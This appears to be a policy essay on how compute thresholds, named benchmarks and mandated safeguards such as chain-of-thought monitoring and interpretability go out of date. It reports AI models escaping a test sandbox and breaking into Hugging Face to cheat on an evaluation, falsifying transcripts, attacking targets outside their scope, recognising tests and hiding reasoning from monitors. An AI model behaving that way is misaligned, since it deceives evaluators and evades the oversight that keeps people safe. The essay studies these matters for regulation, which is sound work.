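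A legislature would have to lower a compute threshold over time to keep covering the same capability, but raise it to keep pace with frontier training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year (g = 3), a threshold of 10^26 FLOP set in October 2023 would have had to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 by October 2026 to cover the same capability. To keep pace with frontier training compute growing fourfold a year, it would have had to rise to 6.4 × 10^27, about 1,700 times as high. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26, while Anthropic recommends lowering the American one to 10^25.

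### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some took considerably less. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes the stages after pretraining, so it covers much the same compute as California's definition.

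This is the strongest public evidence that the American threshold no longer matches the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the algorithmic research. If so, g in the formula would rise over time, and a schedule of thresholds based on past rates would fall behind.

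McCandlish's statement gave no figure for any individual model, and "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guesses that the models below the threshold include several versions of Opus, the next tier down. If both are true, the threshold still separates Anthropic's very strongest models from the rest. Anthropic also wants a lower threshold, which gives it a reason to promote this view. However, McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, and says that publishing the information puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

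California's law could still apply to Anthropic, because a company that has trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and with enough revenue it has to publish a framework. But some duties apply only to particular models. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), disclosures at release are for new or substantially modified frontier models, and incident reports are for incidents related to frontier models. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would require neither, even if it were the most capable model on the market at some dangerous task.

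The disclosure also casts some doubt on projections such as Epoch's. Counting models above a threshold requires estimating the training compute of models whose developers keep it secret, and McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks the figure may be about a quarter of that. If estimates for other companies are similarly high, fewer models have crossed the threshold than the published counts suggest. The threshold would then become over-inclusive later than projected, and the law would already fail to cover a larger number of capable models.

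### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), even though many people expected a frontier AI law to cover this kind of event.

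Two conditions in SB 53 could have excluded the incident from the law's reporting duty. The first is compute, because the duty covers only incidents that pertain to frontier models. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP or less is therefore exempt, whatever it does. The second is harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez explains that a company must generally report within 15 days when unauthorised access or loss of control leads to injuries or damages, and within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's standard for catastrophic risk is much higher. The National Law Review summarises it as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

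McCandlish blames the compute line. According to 凤凰网, relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left the incident outside the law. This explanation is specific, but it comes from a competitor, and McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. California's phrase "reporting threshold" could refer to either the compute line or the harm test. The compute line is therefore the best-supported explanation, but it is unclear whether the break-in would have met the harm test if the models had been above the line. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions no injuries and describes nothing that suggests damage near $1 billion.

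Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP might not have been enough to require a report, because the break-in would also have had to count as a reportable incident. Later proposals went beyond changing the threshold. In August, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models during development for events such as breaking into computer systems. In November, the state recommended expanding incident reporting and setting baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

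The incident is therefore weaker evidence of drift than McCandlish's figures, because a harm test that excludes a break-in without injuries would have excluded it on the day the governor signed the law, regardless of any later change in algorithms.

### The threshold as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that a compute threshold should be a first filter. It would pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, and more precise tests would then determine what the developer has to do. Defenders of compute thresholds do not claim that compute measures risk. A threshold also gives developers early notice and lets outsiders check who is covered, because operations can be counted and large training runs are hard to hide, given the physical infrastructure and power they need.

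Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, criticised the approach in the same year. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training*, she argued that the relationship between compute and risk changes over time and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Thresholds also take no account of how people use a model after training. In most of the later work that Ansari reviews, researchers accept compute as a pre-screen but also want capability evaluations and monitoring after release.

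The filter defence answers part of Hooker's criticism, because a filter can be crude if a second stage corrects it. If developers released 40 models in a year and ten were dangerous, a low threshold might catch 30 models, including all ten dangerous ones, and regulators would examine 20 models unnecessarily. A higher threshold might catch 15, of which six are dangerous. A larger share of the models caught would be dangerous (40%, against 33%), but four dangerous models would never reach the second stage. Misses are therefore much worse than false alarms in a first filter.

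McCandlish's disclosure is evidence that the American threshold misses models that deserve a closer look. In 2026, several models that pushed the frontier were below it, and such models deserve scrutiny even though they are not necessarily dangerous. This is a serious problem for the defence of 10^26 as the right number. It is less serious for compute thresholds in general, because a lower threshold would catch more of these models, though it would also raise more false alarms. Hooker's point about stability still applies to a lower threshold. At g = 3, moving from 10^26 to 10^25 delays the problem by about two years.

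Developers don't always know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, because California's definition also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and later modifications. A company that plans a first run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP starts below the threshold, but crosses it if it later adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The company can plan for this, but it may not decide how much to add until months after the first run ends.

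Checking compute from outside is harder than the defence implies. Ansari, in the paper on hardware, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. The errors in outside estimates of Claude's training compute show how far a reported figure could be wrong without outsiders noticing. Better checks are possible, since cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. Software has also identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations would be more reliable, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use.

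A missed model matters less if the law gives officials another way to cover it. The EU's rebuttable presumption and the Commission's power to designate smaller models come close to the filter Heim and Koessler describe, because officials can exempt models the threshold wrongly includes and add models it misses. The American state laws have only the filter, so California's regulators cannot cover a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP unless the legislature changes the definition.

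## How long does a named evaluation stay informative?

If a compute threshold is only a first filter, regulators need another way to identify the dangerous models among those it catches. The obvious candidate is an evaluation of what a model can do. A statute could name one and set a pass mark, though none of the four laws does this. Several well-known tests have recently gone from very hard to almost useless in little more than a year, so a named test could go out of date at least as fast as a compute threshold.

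### Reaching the ceiling

A test stops measuring progress once models answer nearly every question correctly. The best-documented case is FrontierMath Tier 4, which came out in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it consisted of 50 mathematics problems, the hardest of which would take a specialist several days. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best model scored 6.3% that month and most leading models scored zero. In September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the new model.

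A legislature would have had trouble predicting that date. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. A straight line through the July and January scores reaches about 64% in September, although corrections to the test may explain part of the later jump. Starting with a harder test doesn't guarantee that it will stay informative either. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that designers aim for a starting score between 0.1% and 10%, and FrontierMath Tier 4 started in that range.

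Tests of hacking skill show a similar pattern. Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored just over 17%, according to AI World. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% when it had 30 attempts at each challenge, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview needed only one attempt to solve each challenge Anthropic gave it. *Section 3*, a summary of that model's system card, adds that Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough.

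By September, Anthropic was highlighting newer tests such as ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it that same month. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with simulated attacks on whole networks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a model has completed all of these simulations, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts at an industrial control system. The institute is building harder simulations with active defences.

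Models have scored further below the maximum on biology tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025, measures whether a model can troubleshoot complex laboratory work. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% at launch, and TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. In 2026, a pre-release model outperformed every other model SecureBio had tested.

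| Test | Early score | Later score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | Wolf; OpenAI |
| Cybench | About 17% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | 100% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) | AI World; *Section 3* |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model) | 100% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | OpenAI |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 43.8% (o3, 2025) | 48% (Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025) | *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*; TakeOverBench |

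These are prominent cases, so they may exaggerate how quickly tests stop being informative. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used language-model tests and found 29 highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores had bunched together. The share was 43% among tests less than two years old and 55% among tests more than five years old. Some tests therefore last for years, but a legislature that picked a recent one at random would have had a fair chance of getting one already saturated.

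### Ranking models and ruling danger out

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the margin of error:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s1 − s5) / SE

Here s1 and s5 are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the gap between them. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 80%, their method gives an SE of about 10 percentage points, so R is 1.47 and S is 0.11, which is low. If the fifth-best model scores 92% instead, S rises to 0.86, above their 0.7 threshold for high.

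Saturated tests make it hard to rank models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing cyberattacks, but that people missed the difference partly because scores on many of the tests they used were close to the maximum.

A regulator usually asks instead whether a model falls below a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic calls evaluations that answer this question "rule-out" evaluations. A model that does badly on one lacks the capability, while a model that does well may still lack it, but the test can no longer show that. A "rule-in" evaluation sets a higher bar, and passing it is evidence of danger.

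A test can be useful for ranking models without being able to rule out a dangerous capability, or the reverse. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialities, and o3 outperformed 94% of them. So on the day the test was released, it could rank models but could not rule out expert-level troubleshooting in the best one. Conversely, if every model scored between 2% and 4% on a well-designed test of weapon-building skill, the results would be very reassuring about all of them, even though the test would be useless for ranking them.

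Replacing an outgrown test with a harder one makes it possible to rank models again, but it may not help rule out danger. If a novice needs only moderately skilled help to build a weapon, a model could fail every question on a test for leading specialists and still be dangerous.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated biology tests for help to state weapons programmes were largely saturated and "no longer provide meaningful signal for rule-out", meaning that they could no longer help show that a model lacked the dangerous capability. It relied instead on trials with human participants and on experts who probed the model. It also said that its hacking tests could no longer track progress, though it had no formal danger threshold for hacking. On the automation of AI research, Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set in advance as the limit for a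 straightforward rule-out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's conclusion then rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the thresholds, and none of this means that it was dangerous. But the evidence had shifted from scores to opinions, and it continued to shift. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a model from September 2026, agreed that the model probably could not replace the specialists needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon. It also noted that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

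Anthropic had already changed its policy in February to put less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds, according to *Section 2*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

### Leaks, tools and incentives

A score can also stop being informative long before it reaches the maximum. If test questions and answers appear online, a developer may train on them by accident, and the model can then recite an answer without having the skill. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra had seen the old software flaws in ExploitBench, so it built a version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Leaked answers could explain the drop, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. Leaks make a model look more capable than it is, so in a test for danger they at least lead to more caution rather than less.

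A model's score depends as much on the software around it as on the questions. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, with the standard interface and 99.9% with another. Anthropic used experimental software to more than double Claude Opus 4.6's performance on one research task. A statute could fix the tools and the budget, but they would soon fall behind what users have. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models process ten times as much text on each FrontierMath problem because they kept reaching the old limit. If the statute didn't specify the tools, a developer could choose weak ones. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 estimated that the human participants in a test of RNA design had two to ten times the model's resources, so they suspected that the test understated its ability.

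Developers usually want high scores, but on a required test of dangerous skills they would want low ones. They could lower a model's score by removing particular knowledge from the training data or by training the model to refuse. On two other biology tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, yet did better than the pre-release model on those they answered. A low score may therefore reflect refusals that a determined user might overcome. To account for this, Anthropic also tests versions without safety training, and a statute would have to require the same.

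Tests also contain mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A law that named the original version would have kept the errors. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a wrong answer key typically lowers a capable model's score, which makes the model look safer.

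### Models that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of AI sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because a model may not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks.

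Recognising a test only spoils it if the model then acts differently, for example by hiding a skill or behaving well because someone is watching. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. It also cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it studied.

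For now, this is a stronger reason to doubt tests of how a model tends to behave than tests of what it knows. A test set by statute would be especially vulnerable, because its format would be public and stay the same for years.

### Dangers outside the test

Even a perfect test covers only what its designers thought of. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible hacking task will attack targets outside its authorised scope. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A legislature that had listed hacking tests a year earlier would probably have chosen tests of skill, such as Cybench, which do not measure whether a model stays within its authorised scope.

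### A biology test in a 2025 statute

Suppose a legislature passes a law in mid-2025 that requires developers to install a listed set of safeguards on any model that scores 50% or more on the Virology Capabilities Test. That threshold is more than twice the experts' average score and just above the best model's score at the time, so the law restricts nobody at first.

In 2025, o3 passes with 43.8%. The regulator can conclude that the release is lawful, but not that the model is harmless, since it already troubleshoots better than most virologists. In May of that year, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in several ways and could not rule out that it would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. According to a summary of its 2025 *System card*, the company therefore applied stronger safeguards, which the statute might not have required.

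Claude Opus 4.5 passes late in the year with a score of 48%. The test has 322 questions, so the standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 322), or 2.8 percentage points. The regulator cannot reliably distinguish this model from one that scores 51%, and a different prompt might reverse the result.

Early in 2026, a developer submits a model that could answer 60% of the questions correctly but refuses 35% of them. That refusal rate is at the low end of the range SecureBio found on the other two tests. If the refusals are spread evenly across the questions, the model scores 0.65 × 60%, or 39%. It passes more comfortably than the weaker models of 2025, and the regulator does not learn what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

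By September 2026, another model answers every question, scores 60% and fails. Its developer has to install the listed safeguards, which may well be useful. But the regulator learns little from the result, because Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. The open question now is whether a model can replace scarce specialists, and a troubleshooting test cannot answer it. The law would treat a model that can replace them the same as one that cannot, because both would fail the test.

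By then, the statute applies the 2025 safeguards to nearly every strong model that answers the questions. This is less harmful than an outdated test that dangerous models pass. A legislature can make the less harmful outcome more likely by attaching duties to a high score and never treating a low score as proof of safety.

### Alternatives to naming a test

Legislators could name the property to be evaluated without specifying a test, for example by requiring developers to evaluate whether a model gives novices significant help with biological weapons. Such wording would last longer, but developers would no longer know before release that their evaluations were good enough. The regulator would also have to judge the choice of questions, tools and experts. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 accepted Anthropic's conclusion but objected to the small number of experts and the lack of an independent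 assessment. If the law named only the property, such objections could become legal disputes.

A public body could instead hold a secret set of questions. The United States has moved in this direction. In July, The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) reported that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Secrecy reduces leaks and makes it possible to check for them. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, can see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original version, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the withheld ones, so there was no sign that OpenAI had trained the model to do well on those 28.

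Keeping the questions secret did not stop models from outgrowing FrontierMath, though. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, but only four of the 60 tests they studied were private, too few to settle whether secrecy helps. They suggest rotating hidden subsets of questions and deciding in advance when to retire a test. With rotation, a fixed pass mark would not hold models to a consistent standard, since 50% on a harder set shows more ability than 50% on an easier one. The public body could have experts sit every new set and define the pass mark relative to their score, but this would be expensive.

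Developers cannot practice on a secret test and may learn late in a project that a model has failed. They also have to trust questions that outsiders cannot check for errors. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the questions may not stay secret for long.

The EU's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations lets a better test replace a worse one without an amendment. But developers have to guess which test a regulator will consider current, and a test that is state of the art when training starts may be saturated by the time the model is released.

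State-of-the-art evaluations may also be inadequate. A developer that used the best automated biology tests available in February 2026 might have met a duty to use the state of the art and still have been unable to rule out the higher level of danger. The law would have to specify what happens after an inconclusive result. If the developer bears the burden of proof, it must add safeguards or find better evidence, but if the law requires only the evaluation, the developer has complied and can release the model.

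## Which mandated safeguards go out of date, and which last?

When evaluations cannot rule out a dangerous capability, a developer has to rely on safeguards, and legislators may want to require some of them directly. How long such a requirement stays useful depends largely on whether it specifies a technique or a function.

A technique is one way of doing a job, such as fine-tuning a model on human ratings or running a particular filter over its outputs. A function is the job itself, such as keeping outsiders from copying the weights. A requirement that names a function is narrower than a goal-based duty. For example, a developer with a duty to prevent catastrophes could argue that it doesn't need an off switch, but a developer with a duty to be able to shut its models down needs one and can choose the design.

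To judge how durable a requirement is, legislators can ask what has to stay true for it to keep helping.

| Requirement | Names a | What has to stay true |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model with human feedback | Technique | People can judge the model's answers, and no other training method works better |
| Use a particular watermark | Technique | Nobody finds a cheap way to remove it |
| Use a particular output filter | Technique | Attackers do not find a phrasing that the filter misses |
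| Read the model's written reasoning | Technique | The model writes down the reasoning that matters |
| Restrict access to the weights | Function | Anyone who copies the weights can run the model |
| Keep the ability to shut the model down | Function | The developer controls the computers that run it |
| Report serious incidents | Function | The developer notices them, and the legal definition covers them |
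| Protect whistleblowers | Function | Employees know things that regulators do not |

Whether a specific technique works depends on how developers build models and how attackers behave, which can change within months. Functions such as shutdown and whistleblowing depend mostly on how companies and computers work in general, but they can still fail. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot switch off other people's copies, so a shutdown duty like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047 would then achieve little. Whistleblowers will have less to report if AI agents take over work that employees used to see.

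### Reading a model's written reasoning

Current models can do only so much in one step of computation, so they solve hard problems by writing down intermediate results and using them as input for the next step. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Developers can read it or have software flag suspicious passages. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts that in 2025 researchers from several leading companies called this a "unique" but "fragile" opportunity for safety. A legislature looking for a concrete safeguard that year might well have mandated this kind of monitoring.

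In September 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model with recurrent depth, a design in which the model repeats some of its internal computation before writing anything. According to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* (Kahn, 2026), this saves computing power, but part of the reasoning is no longer in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

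Written reasoning has nonetheless become less informative. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

New architectures are only part of the cause. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over its chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent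 models will be harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought.

The effect of a 2025 mandate would have depended on its wording. If it had required developers to run a monitor on the written reasoning, OpenAI could have complied and still released Astra, even though the monitor had less reasoning to read. A rule that models reason only in readable text might have banned Astra's design, which some safety researchers would have welcomed. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, if the reports were true. But every model does some of its reasoning internally, so legislators would have had to decide how much to allow. Banning one architecture also would not have stopped the decline that comes from better training.

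A reporting duty is more likely to last through this kind of change. The 2025 paper recommended that developers evaluate and report how easily people can monitor their models. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice makes such a report a filing to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. If the technique stops working, the regulator should learn of it from the filing.

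### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model, regardless of what the model writes. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for the equivalent of an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

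The leading method at the time used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into "features", each matching a concept people can recognise. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the company had probably found 3% of them at most.

Amodei opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage because it was unclear what a law should ask companies to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. If a legislature had still required developers to map every new model with sparse autoencoders, the law would have stayed tied to that method as research priorities changed. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering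 and towards solving practical safety problems (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Anthropic then developed a different tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It uses two copies of a model, trained together. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not mention it. Training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

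On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to work likely to improve safety within 18 months. This work includes monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, which Anthropic needs partly because models' written reasoning may reveal less in future. The team does not yet consider these newer tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard, so a law that required them instead of sparse autoencoders would also be premature.

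Research could change direction again. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data. Sceptics quoted in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) include Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

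Even if Cammarata is right, the imagined mandate would have required the wrong tool, because the essay recommends studying neurons directly rather than extracting features with a second model. The mandate would also have forced developers to assign interpretability specialists to the required maps instead of building the newer tools.

### Human testers and automated ones

A requirement about how to test a safeguard can go out of date as quickly as one about the safeguard itself. Anthropic uses filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and pays outsiders who find ways around them. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that found at least as many serious weaknesses as its hundreds of outside testers combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached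 the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

This is one company's assessment of its own system, but it shows how a law requiring a bounty programme could have gone out of date within a year. Such a law would have done little harm, since a developer can run both kinds of test, unless regulators had taken participants' failure to break a filter as proof that it was strong. An automated attacker might still have defeated it.

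### Forced password changes

Mandated safeguards have a longer history in computer security. In 2003, Bill Burr, a manager at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote an eight-page appendix on passwords, which NIST published the following year. Burr recommended mixing types of characters and changing passwords every 90 days (Reilly, 2017, *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*). Federal agencies, universities and large companies adopted the advice, and many made it compulsory for their staff and customers.

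Requiring people to change their passwords every 90 days often offered little protection, because many made only small changes. Slashdot's *The Man Who Wrote the Password Rules Regrets Doing So* gives the example of changing "Pa55word!1" to "Pa55word!2", which a thief who knew the old password could easily guess. The reasoning behind the rule was plausible, since a password stolen at a random point in the cycle would stop working after 45 days on average.

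The security blog Bentham's Gaze describes frustration and wasted time for probably hundreds of millions of people over nearly 15 years. If 100 million people spent five minutes on each of four forced changes, they would lose about 33 million hours a year.

NIST reversed the advice in June 2017, two years after similar British guidance. Its 2017 text said organisations should not require periodic password changes, and its 2025 edition prohibits them from doing so. NIST now requires a change only when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. The new rule drops the fixed schedule but keeps its purpose, which is to make stolen passwords useless.

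Revising the document did not immediately change what people did. Seven years after the reversal, Hickford (2024) told NIST in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration* that many security professionals still thought NIST recommended regular password changes.

The password rule, however, was probably wrong from the start rather than made obsolete by new technology. Digital Trends reports that Burr had no data on real passwords and relied on a paper from the 1980s, so better evidence in 2003 would have helped more than a faster way to amend the rule. Mandating sparse autoencoders in 2025 would have carried a similar risk, because researchers had not yet shown that the method could reliably find dangerous tendencies.

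### The DES encryption standard

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was a sound rule that went out of date. The US government adopted it in 1977 for federal agencies' sensitive but unclassified data, and banks and other companies used it widely. DES encrypts data with a 56-bit key, so an attacker who tries every key has to test up to 2^56, or about 7.2 × 10^16. Almost no one could do that in 1977, although the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that year that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day.

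Computers became cheaper, as expected. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine costing less than $250,000. NIST had begun looking for a successor in January 1997. In 1999 it told agencies to use Triple DES, which applies DES three times, and to keep ordinary DES only in older systems. After an open competition with 15 candidates, it published the Advanced Encryption Standard in November 2001. NIST withdrew DES in May 2005, nearly seven years after the 1998 demonstration.

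During the transition, organisations had to accept slower encryption under Triple DES and buy new equipment. They also could not protect messages that an eavesdropper had already recorded, because anyone who could afford to search the keys could now read those messages.

The new standard's shortest key has 128 bits, so trying every key takes 2^72, or about 4.7 × 10^21, times as much work. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, each extra bit adds two years of protection and the 72 extra bits add 144, unless somebody finds a better attack. A standard that names a technique can therefore last a long time if the people writing it can predict how the technique will weaken and leave a large enough margin. No comparable calculation exists for written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues can show that it is becoming less useful, but they can't show when it will stop being useful enough.

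### When an old safeguard is better than none

A safeguard can be out of date and still prevent harm. Even after 1998, DES encryption kept out thieves who could not afford a code-breaking machine. OpenAI reported that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that OpenAI was not running that monitor at the time. OpenAI's estimate is hypothetical, and an older monitor might have performed worse, but a law requiring some form of monitoring could well have helped even as the technique weakened.

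A legal minimum can also leave room for stronger safeguards. If a rule requires encryption at least as strong as DES, rather than DES itself, organisations can use a stronger cipher. By contrast, an organisation whose contract required password changes every 90 days could not have followed NIST's later advice against routine changes without breaking the contract.

Even a minimum requirement that permits better methods can do harm if meeting it takes effort that developers would otherwise spend on those methods. An automatic monitor takes relatively little effort to maintain, but compulsory maps of every model's features could occupy much of a small research team, so the maps would have to be much more useful than the monitor to justify requiring them.

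An old safeguard can be worse than none if it gives false assurance. *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, NIST's FAQ, gives this as a reason not to require routine password changes, since attackers can apply the same predictable alterations that users make. A model's written reasoning can also mislead. Henry reports that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, found that the models had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications were small, but METR could not rule out having missed more convincing ones.

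Whether false assurance outweighs the benefit depends on how much people relax. Suppose that without a monitor a developer restricts its agents so tightly that they make 100 harmful attempts a year, all of which succeed. With a monitor that stops a share d of attempts, the developer gives the agents more freedom, and the number of attempts rises by a factor of k:

Successful attempts = 100 × k × (1 − d)

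Suppose 100 attempts would succeed without a monitor, and having one leads the developer to relax, which multiplies the number of attempts by k. If k is 3, there are 300 attempts, and a monitor that stops 90% of them lets 30 succeed. If the monitor weakens until it stops only 50%, 150 succeed, which is worse than having no monitor. The monitor helps only while d, the share of attempts it stops, is above 1 − 1/k, or 67% in this example. If the developer does not relax at all, k is 1 and any working monitor helps.

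## How can developers end up outside a fixed threshold or definition?

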